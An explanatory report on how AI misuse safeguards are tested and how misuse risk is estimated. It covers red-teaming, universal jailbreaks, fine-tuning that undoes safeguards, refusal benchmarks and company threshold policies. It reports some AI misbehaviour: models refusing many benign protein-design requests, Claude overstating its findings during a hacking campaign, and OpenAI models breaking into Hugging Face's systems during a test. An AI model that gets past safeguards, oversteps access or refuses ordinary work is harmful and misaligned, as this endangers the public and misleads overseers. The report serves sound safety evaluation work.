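Suppose two chatbots both give a novice no useful help with a weapon. One is a weak model without safeguards, and the other is a very capable model behind good filters. Testing the two services would give the same result, but only the second becomes dangerous if someone steals its weights or gets past the filters. Evaluators can test a model's capabilities to learn how much depends on the safeguards, then test how well those safeguards work.

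Anthropic's recent models show why the difference matters. Anthropic warned in its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity if it had no safeguards. Only vetted organisations can use the newest version of Mythos, Fable's less restricted counterpart, according to the product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Running a safeguard test

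Practice 4.2 of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines describes red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries trying to get past the safeguards. The developer first sets a goal and a measure of success. For a threat profile involving a novice, for example, the goal might be to get usable answers to 20 questions within a week, and the measure might be the number of answers an expert accepts. If the real task is too dangerous to attempt, the team can use a proxy task, but it should be at least as easy as the real one, including any difficulty the safeguards add. Otherwise the team might fail at the proxy even though an attacker would succeed at the real task.

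The institute recommends choosing testers who are capable of breaking the safeguards. They need relevant expertise, independence from the developer and no incentive to be lenient. They should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. The developer should also consider waiving its terms of service and legal claims for testers, since they may hold back if they fear a ban or a lawsuit.

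The developer then compares the team's skill, resources and time with those of the assumed attacker. A few testers working for two weeks can't match thousands of users who have a year. To compensate, the developer can give the team extra access to the model or divide a complex task into parts. It can also leave a wider margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning after release.

The team should consider every level of access an attacker might have, from the public interface to the weights, and find the least access it needs to succeed. It can also repeat the test without safeguards. If it fails both with and without them, the model may lack the capability, so the first failure is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

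*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as an attack produces harmful content, without finding out whether a user could act on it.

### Why refusal rates mislead

The simplest measure of a safeguard is the share of requests a model refuses. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested whether this share identifies the safest models. They wrote 47 sets of three requests for help with protein design. Within each set the task stays the same, but the protein comes from a human (benign), a serious pathogen (borderline), or a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin (dual-use). They sent each request to 19 models five times, and other models classified the answers.

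The researchers measured how well each model distinguished between requests with a statistic called Youden's J:

J = (share of dual-use requests refused) − (share of benign requests refused)

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing, and a perfect score is 1. The last column of the table shows a separate set of 15 requests that any model should refuse.

| Model | All three types refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | Clearly harmful refused |
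|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 1.3% | 0.01 | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most requests but hardly distinguished between them. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more requests than Opus 4.6, but the higher rate alone doesn't show that safety improved. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so the increase came entirely from the other two types, mostly from benign requests.

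J has weaknesses too. The dual-use requests describe legitimate research, so refusing them is not always right. Replacing them in the formula with the 15 clearly harmful requests raises Gemini's J from 0.13 to 0.92, above that of every Claude model tested. J also weights both kinds of error equally, although a developer may consider one answer that helps a bioterrorist far worse than many wrongful refusals of scientists. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it knowingly accepted many wrongful blocks for this reason.

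A count of refusals also misses partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview partly answered 64% of the dual-use requests, with caveats or omissions. Weidener and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine of the 18 leading models they compared. They sent plain requests without trying to get past the safeguards, so their results show how models treat ordinary users but not how well the models resist attackers.

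### Which safeguard did the work

A request may pass through several safeguards in turn. A company that builds a biology assistant on someone else's model might add its own filter, then credit the filter with refusals that the model's provider had already made. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, separates the two contributions:

total selectivity = provider's selectivity + change due to the added safeguard

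Selectivity is calculated like J, but counts warnings and deletions as well as refusals. Mahato reused the benign and dual-use requests from RefusalBench. Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 47 dual-use requests and 21 of the 47 benign ones, a selectivity of 55.3 percentage points. Adding a filter based on text features did not change this result. Adding a second model as moderator blocked two more benign requests, which lowered selectivity by 4.3 points. Neither addition could have raised selectivity, because Opus had already refused every dual-use request.

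Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fairer test of the added safeguards because its provider's refusals had zero selectivity. The safeguards contributed 6.4 and 2.1 points, too little to rule out chance.

Mahato then tested the two Opus systems on 104 new pairs of requests. Both still distinguished harmful from benign requests, but they blocked 30% and 40% of the benign ones, above the 20% limit Mahato had set in advance. Opus by itself blocked 30%, and no added safeguard can restore an answer the provider has refused to give.

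"Uplift" in the paper's title means a change in benchmark results, since the study had no human participants. Mahato also tried to measure how much information remained after a safeguard edited an answer, but the automated judges correctly identified the direction of known edits only 36% to 59% of the time, below the required 90%. The study therefore can't show that any safeguard removed dangerous information or reduced biological risk.

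### How much effort an attack takes

Red teams can measure the time or money they need to defeat a safeguard. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes searches for universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. The institute found one in every system it tested. But for biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

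The institute's Xander Davies gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) also reports that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Developers therefore can't expect a more capable model to be harder to misuse, and have to work on its safeguards directly.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, measures cost instead of time. When the testers find no universal jailbreak, they report a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding one. For example, if each attempt costs $10 and 300 independent attempts fail, the success rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence, so a success would cost at least about $1,000 on average. This limit applies only to the kind of attack the testers tried.

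A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break would stop many casual users but not an organised group with months to spare. The first attacker may also publish the method, and others could then use it until the developer responds. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore asks developers to consider which attack methods might become public and how quickly they could block them. *AI Security Leaderboard* found that some safeguards were strong while others failed quickly and cheaply, so an attacker blocked by one company's model may just switch to a competitor's.

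### Uplift with the safeguards on

The most relevant measure is how much the protected product helps a person. An ideal trial would have three groups: one with only the internet, one with the protected product and one with the unprotected model. If their success rates were 5%, 8% and 20% (invented numbers), the unprotected model would add 15 percentage points to the internet-only rate, and the safeguards would prevent 12 of them.

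Active Site's laboratory trial gave participants models without safety classifiers, so it can't show how much protection those classifiers would have provided. The trial in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used models with safeguards, and novices with models still did much better than those without. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" obtaining dual-use information despite the safeguards.

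That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it came from participants' notes, which were mostly free text, and not from a survey question. The study used a language model to search the notes for signs that participants had struggled with refusals or safety filters. It found such signs for 10.4%. The other 89.6% could include people who met a refusal and didn't mention it, and people whose questions never triggered a safeguard. The published percentages for this group also fit counts out of 77, although only 57 people took part in the whole trial, so the analysis may have counted some people more than once.

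The researchers also looked for mentions of a model refusing to answer. They found such mentions for 24.7% of participants who worked with models and 22.1% of those who worked without them. Because the second group had no model that could refuse, this measure is too unreliable to show how often safeguards intervened.

Some safeguards did respond to the material. When the researchers gave a long virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the requests. But participants could choose among several models, so a refusal from one did not necessarily stop them. A safeguard that never activates also helps an attacker as much as one that fails. The novices' higher scores are therefore better evidence of the remaining risk than the 89.6% figure.

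### When anyone can download the model

Users can alter a model they have downloaded, and the developer can't withdraw it. Tests of the original version therefore give only a lower bound on the worst case, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. It asks developers to assess the range of altered versions people might make.

Evaluators test safeguards by trying to undo them and then repeating the capability tests. They can measure the effort this takes in training steps, which are small updates to the model's weights. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that designers of defences against such tampering often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best held for only several hundred. A developer should therefore have someone else test a defence before relying on it.

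Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained them for harm to test the effects of tampering. Zhang reports that the larger one came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Other open-weight models did about as well, which suggests a small marginal risk, but OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), no other developer of a leading open-weight model was known to have reported testing it this way before release.

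The case for open release is substantial. Researchers can study and modify the model, organisations can adapt it and run it on their own machines, and control of the technology is less concentrated. Outsiders can also run tampering tests without the developer's permission, which makes it easier to check the developer's claims. Supporters add that more people can find and fix security flaws, though Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one that defenders missed.

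Closed models that customers can fine-tune need the same safeguard tests as open-weight models, because fine-tuning can undo their safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting downloads misses the main weakness for this reason. However, developers of closed models can screen the training data, monitor how customers use the fine-tuned model and stop offering fine-tuning. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

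A closed model's safeguards can delay misuse of a new capability only until an open-weight model has the same capability, because attackers then no longer need to defeat those safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

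## Estimating harm from measured capability

Capability tests, uplift trials and safeguard tests measure properties of a model or the people who use it. To convert those measurements into an estimate of harm from misuse, a developer also has to estimate how many people attempt an attack, how often they try and how much damage they do when they succeed.

### The calculation

The expected harm from one kind of attack in a year is

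expected harm = N × A × P × H

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates annual losses from cyberattacks using four terms: the number of actors who attempt the attack (N), the number of attempts each makes in a year (A), the probability that an attempt succeeds (P), and the average harm from a success (H).

To find the marginal risk, an analyst works out the expected harm with the model (subscript 1) and without it (subscript 0), then subtracts:

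marginal risk = N₁A₁P₁H₁ − N₀A₀P₀H₀

The analyst repeats this for each kind of attack and adds up the results. A model can change any of the terms. It might lead more people to try, make each attempt quicker, raise the chance of success or make it possible to attack larger targets.

| Term | What tests can show | What else an analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Almost nothing | Intelligence, records of past plots, judgments about motives |
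| Attempts per actor | Time and cost per attempt, mainly for cyberattacks | Records of past campaigns, the risk of arrest |
| Probability of success | Much of it, through capability tests, uplift trials and red-teaming | Estimates for steps that are too dangerous to test, and for defenders' reactions |
| Harm per success | Which targets are within reach | Losses from past attacks, expert judgment |

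Tests mostly help estimate P, but errors in the other terms affect the harm estimate just as much. If a developer measured P perfectly but knew the number of actors only to within a factor of ten, the estimate of harm would be at least that uncertain. In Practice 1.3 of its draft guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to consider the number of malicious actors, their willingness and capacity to cause harm, physical barriers, and how well society could defend itself. It suggests both quantitative and qualitative assessments where possible.

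### A worked example

Suppose an attack has five independent steps and an actor has a 30% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If a model raises the chance to 90% on two of the steps, the overall chance becomes 0.9² × 0.3³, or 2.2%, which is nine times as high. The other three steps still cap the overall chance at 0.3³, or 2.7%, however good the model becomes at those two.

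Suppose that 20 groups each make one attempt a year and that a successful attack kills 100 people on average. Without the model, an attack succeeds about once in 20 years, so the expected toll is 5 deaths a year. With the model, the expected toll is 44, so the marginal risk is 39 deaths a year. If the attack also looks easier and twice as many groups try, the toll rises from 44 to 87, an increase that no test of the model would reveal.

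The cap holds only if each step has a single route. If an actor can try two independent routes with chances p₁ and p₂, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Adding a second 30% route to each of the three remaining steps would raise each step's chance of success to 51% and the cap from 2.7% to 13%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that some stages of a biological attack have alternative routes, so a simple product of single steps understates the risk.

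### When the same person does every step

The example also assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. But the same person or group usually does all the steps, and someone who is good at one tends to be good at the rest.

In Active Site's laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.42-fold gain for a typical task. If that gain applied to three independent tasks in a row, the gain for the sequence would be 1.42³, or about 2.9-fold, but their estimate for the trial's three-task core sequence was only 1.32-fold.

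The two estimates measure slightly different things. The 1.42 is a prediction for new people attempting a new task of the same general kind, while the 1.32 is an estimate for three particular tasks, including DNA assembly, where language models seemed to help least. Both are uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect.

Still, correlation between tasks could produce a gap this large by itself. If half of a group can do every task and the other half can do none, each task has a 50% success rate, and so does the whole sequence. If a model then raises the capable share to 71%, success at each task and at the whole sequence rises 1.42-fold, instead of 2.9-fold for the sequence.

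The trial's raw results also support this. Among people with only the internet, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If success at the two tasks were independent, about 2% would have done both, but 6.6% did. The comparison is rough because that is only five people, but it suggests that assuming independence can underestimate how often people succeed without a model and overestimate how much the model adds.

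Analysts can avoid assuming that the steps are independent by estimating the chance of each step for an actor who has already completed the earlier ones. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the right overall probability even when the steps are correlated. The conditional probabilities are hard to measure, though. Participants in the laboratory trial did the tasks separately and never carried one project from start to finish. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analysis and laboratory work, so an analyst can't safely multiply figures for different steps taken from these different sources.

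### Published models of cyber risk

Murray and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They first estimated the four terms in each model for a world in which AI gave attackers negligible help. They based these estimates on threat intelligence, police and industry data, and case studies. An outside expert reviewed each model.

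They then asked how the terms would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Nine cybersecurity experts each gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. They discussed their differences and then answered again. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible annual losses instead of a single figure.

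A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so the human panel covered only ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

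In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected losses. The losses fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall looks like an artefact of the experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut out rare, very costly attacks and so lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models also leave out safeguards and any response by defenders. Because models now solve nearly all of Cybench, the terms that depend on it can't register further progress.

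*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) studies a narrower danger, self-spreading programs that destroy data, for which the historical evidence is unusually good. In April 2017 a group leaked powerful hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. The paper estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions could have caused about $100 billion. The leak suggests that some actors were willing to launch such attacks and mainly lacked the tools.

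In each round, 17 to 21 experts and superforecasters considered a scenario in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop similar tools within three months. The risk model then implied $1 billion to $10 billion a year in added expected damage from the first major worm attack, with wide intervals. Direct estimates of the overall risk rose three- to fivefold. The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed sharply about its components, especially how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level hackers are. Their agreement on the total is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because different errors in the components may have cancelled out.

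Anterola and colleagues calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in expected harm from cybercrime as a whole. They present the figure as an illustration, and most of its inputs are their own assumptions. The figure is proportional to current cybercrime damage, which *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying only that estimate across its interval gives added harm of about $14 billion to $136 billion a year.

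About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders can use AI too. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the harm from these crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion. Anterola and colleagues also multiply harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for downloadable weights. To reduce the added harm from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion a year, restrictions alone would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Nobody has shown that any existing safeguards achieve this.

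### Models of biological risk

Models of biological attacks have much less history to draw on, because there are almost no records of sophisticated attacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early risk models must therefore rely heavily on expert judgment, and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses such judgment to estimate the risks of power plants. However, reactor parts such as pumps and valves do have failure records.

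A risk model by Luca Righetti at GovAI combines historical cases, expert estimates and rates from comparable events. It starts from a result that a trial could in principle measure, such as a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates who can make a complex pathogen. It then estimates how much that rise would increase the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. A developer could therefore use a trial result as an input to the model, but would still need to know how many graduates want to cause an epidemic.

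*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) automates more of the work. A language model writes a plan, and software estimates each step's chance of success from the most similar examples in a reference set. The method multiplies these chances together, then multiplies the result by casualty figures from past incidents. It sets the yearly number of attempts at 30, the number of mass murders in 2017.

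The result depends heavily on that choice of comparison group. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* asks whether a typical American mass shooter, who has no particular expertise, would use a biological weapon if given the chance. If only one in 100 would, the estimate of expected harm would be 100 times too high. Mass murderers might also be the wrong group, because people drawn to biological weapons may never have considered a shooting.

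Anterola and colleagues decided not to calculate a figure for biological harm because, in their view, the number of sophisticated attacks is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often attackers complete the whole chain, and the casualties are hypothetical. Analysts can correct a cyber estimate as data on breaches arrive, but they have no comparable data for biology. Experts can also estimate the final risk directly, as Williams, Righetti and colleagues did in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). This avoids multiplying many uncertain terms but makes it harder to find out why experts disagree.

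### Checking estimates against events

Numerical predictions are easier to disprove than vague ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) gives the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If annual losses barely change, the model's builders know they have to revise it.

Smaller effects are much harder to detect. An extra $10 billion a year in damage would be serious, but it is only 2% of the estimated $500 billion in annual cybercrime damage. Repeating the same survey every year would help, since a constant bias would affect each year equally, but ordinary changes in crime could still hide a 2% rise. The total could also rise just because companies fear AI and spend more on defence, since GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* attributes about $100 billion of it to extra defence spending.

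No published model of AI misuse appears to have been validated against real losses, and one forecast is already out of date. The median expert in Halstead and Righetti's study expected AI to reach the study's hypothetical level of hacking ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because models became much better at developing attacks in 2026.

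Developers' reports on misuse of their own products provide another check. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers, whom the company linked to the Chinese state, used Claude to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, although Claude sometimes overstated its findings.

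Test results from the same period were more reassuring. Claude Opus 4.5, released shortly after the campaign, failed all 15 attempts to complete The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network. But the test required a model to finish the whole attack by itself, while the real hackers could choose among many targets, step in at important decisions and settle for a few successes. A model that can't complete an attack alone can therefore still raise P for a capable group.

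Threat reports cannot replace the tests, because they do not provide success rates. A developer sees only the misuse it detects on its own service, and usually can't tell what the attackers would have achieved without AI. It can't monitor people who run downloaded models. Reports are more useful for identifying which parts of an attack criminals hand over to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe how Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks to choose typical attacks, and then estimated how much AI lowers the cost of the most demanding steps.

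AI's role can be unclear even in a well-documented attack. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool belonged to Binance and the other steps needed no AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026).

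Analysts could attribute anywhere from none to all of the $6.3 billion to AI, depending on whether they think the hackers would have succeeded without the hijacked tool. If Segal is right, the theft is also poor evidence about tests of hacking ability, because those tests measure how much a model helps an attacker, not how much a company's own AI tools expose it to attack.

### What a lack of incidents can show

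If AI had doubled the losses from phishing, banks and police would probably have noticed. A lack of visible change is therefore evidence against a large effect on common crimes, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes.

Suppose the annual chance of an AI-enabled epidemic is either 0.3% or 3%. The chance of going three years without one would be 99% in the first case and 91% in the second, so three such years would barely help distinguish the two. Ruling out the 3% figure at 95% confidence would take nearly a century without an epidemic. Yet if such an epidemic killed a million people, a 3% annual chance would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, even if no such epidemic had ever happened.

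Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. The limit is loose, and it applies to the models people had in those years, so the absence of attacks in 2024 is weak evidence about a model released in late 2026. Secrecy weakens the evidence further, since a group that spent a year failing to make a weapon might never be noticed.

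The same problem affects the worst cyberattacks. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* lists a report by Matthew van der Merwe on catastrophic attacks on the US power grid, meaning attacks that would black out around 100 million people for about a week. That would be roughly 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Records of smaller attacks can show how intruders get in, but not how likely they are to cause damage on that scale. For rare disasters, foiled plots and serious attempts are more informative than completed attacks because there are more of them.

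### The argument over marginal risk

All these calculations compare the world with the model to a world without it. Supporters of measuring this difference, called marginal risk, point out that it avoids blaming a model for dangers that already exist. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects few people and denies its benefits to everyone else. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to consider the tools that malicious actors already have, including existing models.

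But a baseline that includes existing models rises with every release. Suppose each new model increases expected harm by 10%, and developers act only on increases above 20%. No release would prompt action, yet after ten releases the expected harm would be 2.6 times as high. The same thing can happen between competitors. If two companies release equally dangerous open-weight models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its model added almost no harm because the other was available.

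Reflection's small trial of Beam is an example of a moving baseline, because the comparison group used an existing model, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. These low scores are some reassurance about both models. But if both groups had done well, the trial would still have found little difference between them, and the marginal risk would have looked equally small.

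One response is to fix the baseline at a point in the past. Anterola and colleagues quote an OpenAI policy that measures biological assistance against the tools available in 2021, and say that Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, ten small increases in assistance add up to a large one. But the baseline becomes harder to measure over time, because researchers already struggle to stop control groups from using AI, and records from 2021 become a poorer guide to current criminals and defences each year. A fixed baseline can also make a release look dangerous even when stopping it would change little.

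A developer can compare a new model with both the internet alone and the best existing model. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a task with only the internet, 14% with the best existing model and 15% with the new one. The new model adds one percentage point over the existing one, which is the relevant figure for deciding whether to release it. Together, AI models have added ten points over the internet alone, which matters more to a government deciding how much to spend on detecting attacks or controlling materials.

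The comparison with existing models also depends on whether they will remain available. A company can improve the safeguards on a closed model or withdraw it. If a competitor has already used that model to justify releasing open weights, that release then adds more risk than it first seemed to, and nobody can reverse it. A developer planning an open release would therefore do better to compare it only with tools that people will still have in a few years, such as published papers and weights they can already download.

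## Thresholds for action in company policies and law

Estimates of harm are usually too uncertain to settle whether a developer should release a model. Most leading developers instead set capability thresholds, levels of capability at which they require further protection. Setting them in advance lets a developer decide how to respond before it faces pressure to release a finished model on schedule.

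### From a test result to a decision

Nobody can directly measure whether a model meets a threshold such as "could significantly help a novice make a weapon", so evaluators choose proxy tests and a result at which they will act. The developer decides what that action is, such as a stronger safeguard, a delay or restricted access.

Choosing a test means choosing its participants, scenarios and point of comparison. Gupta and colleagues found that company frameworks generally refer to non-experts, reliable production of a weapon and expert-level instruction. For Amazon's trial, they limited the scenarios to attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and compared the model's instruction with that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. Anthropic's main biological threshold refers to non-experts such as people with undergraduate science degrees. Chemistry graduates fit that description but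 were not eligible for Amazon's chemical trial, so a reassuring result from it would not settle whether a model had reached Anthropic's threshold.

A developer also needs a margin of safety, because models improve between tests. Suppose the danger begins when a model scores 50% on some test, and the developer wants to allow for a sixfold increase in training compute before testing again. On the middle curve in the earlier scaling example, a sixfold increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5, so the developer would have to act at a score of 28%. The threshold would be 33% on the flatter curve and 24% on the steeper one.

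Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer of this kind. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field were not designed to establish that buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It could not predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which should warn that a model may reach the real threshold before its next full assessment. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to test more often or move the alert if faster progress makes the buffer too small.

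### Acting too late and acting without need

If the alert is too high, the developer may release a dangerous model without enough protection. If it is too low, the developer may delay a harmless model or block legitimate users. A simple rule weighs the two errors. The developer should act if

p × B > C

where p is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, B is the harm the safeguard would prevent if it does, and C is the cost of the safeguard. With invented figures of $4 billion for B and $200 million for C, the developer should act whenever p is above 5%. At a probability of 10%, the safeguard would be unnecessary nine times out of ten but still worth its cost.

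This is the argument for acting when tests cannot rule out a capability, instead of waiting for proof that it exists. The approach works less well once models pass every available test. Every new model would then need the same protection, and the threshold would no longer separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

### Three company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use thresholds, but the companies differ in what they measure and how firmly they commit to a response. The table is based on version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which was still current in early December; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as the company applied it in September 2026; and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April.

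| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon; or replacing scarce experts in creating new ones | "High": meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | A "critical" level for severe harm and a lower "tracked" level for significant harm |
| Cyber | No separate threshold | "High": removing existing bottlenecks to attacks; "Critical": attacking hardened systems without human guidance | A critical level, but no tracked level |
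| Evidence | Tests and arguments, brought together in a Risk Report every three to six months | Automated tests and expert assessments | Early-warning tests, expert assessments and alert thresholds |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
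| What follows | Filters, access controls, red-teaming and security against theft | High: safeguards before release; Critical: safeguards during development too | Security for the weights, and a reviewed case for safety before outside release |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological thresholds concern different people and use different baselines. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's definition of a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A model reaches it if it can do the job of a specialist who is one of only a few hundred in the world, in helping the team make a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic compares this with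 a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Google DeepMind defines its critical levels by working backwards from severe harm to the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. This ties the threshold to the harm, but analysts could disagree about whether a given model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is somewhat easier to test because it lists things a model must do.

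Anthropic's public models block many hacking requests, but its policy has no cyber threshold, so an outsider can't point to a level of hacking ability at which the policy requires more protection.

The commitments also vary in strength. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or had the required safeguards. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not unconditionally promise to meet the recommendations. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new version is more realistic about what one company can achieve, but gives outsiders fewer firm promises to hold Anthropic to. Anthropic has also stopped specifying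 most tests in advance because it does not yet know which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Competitors' models can affect the decision at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind may judge the added risk of a release to be low if similarly capable models are already available with few protections. Anthropic can make a similar argument, but if that argument plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also disclose how its models compare with its competitors'.

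Outsiders have little formal power over these decisions. Anthropic requires an outside review only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that can largely automate AI research, or when the trust requests one. Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger the requirement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 companies' policies and found rules on accountability in all 12, conditions for halting development in eight, and provisions on elicitation in seven.

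### How OpenAI handled Astra

A company can act before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the unfinished model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Earlier models had reached only the High level.

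The Critical level requires safeguards during development, so OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

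OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer. The threshold was one reason. Another was that in July, during a cyber test, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case therefore doesn't show how long OpenAI would have paused because of Astra's test results alone.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on known browser flaws, but the answers might have leaked into its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating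 system and turned them into working attacks.

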